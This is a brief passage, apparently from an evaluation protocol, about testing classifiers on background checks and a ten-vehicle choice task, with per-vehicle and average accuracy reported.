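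Every classifier should also go through the background checks, then a harder test in which it chooses among all ten vehicles. The results should include accuracy for each vehicle in each group, as well as the average.
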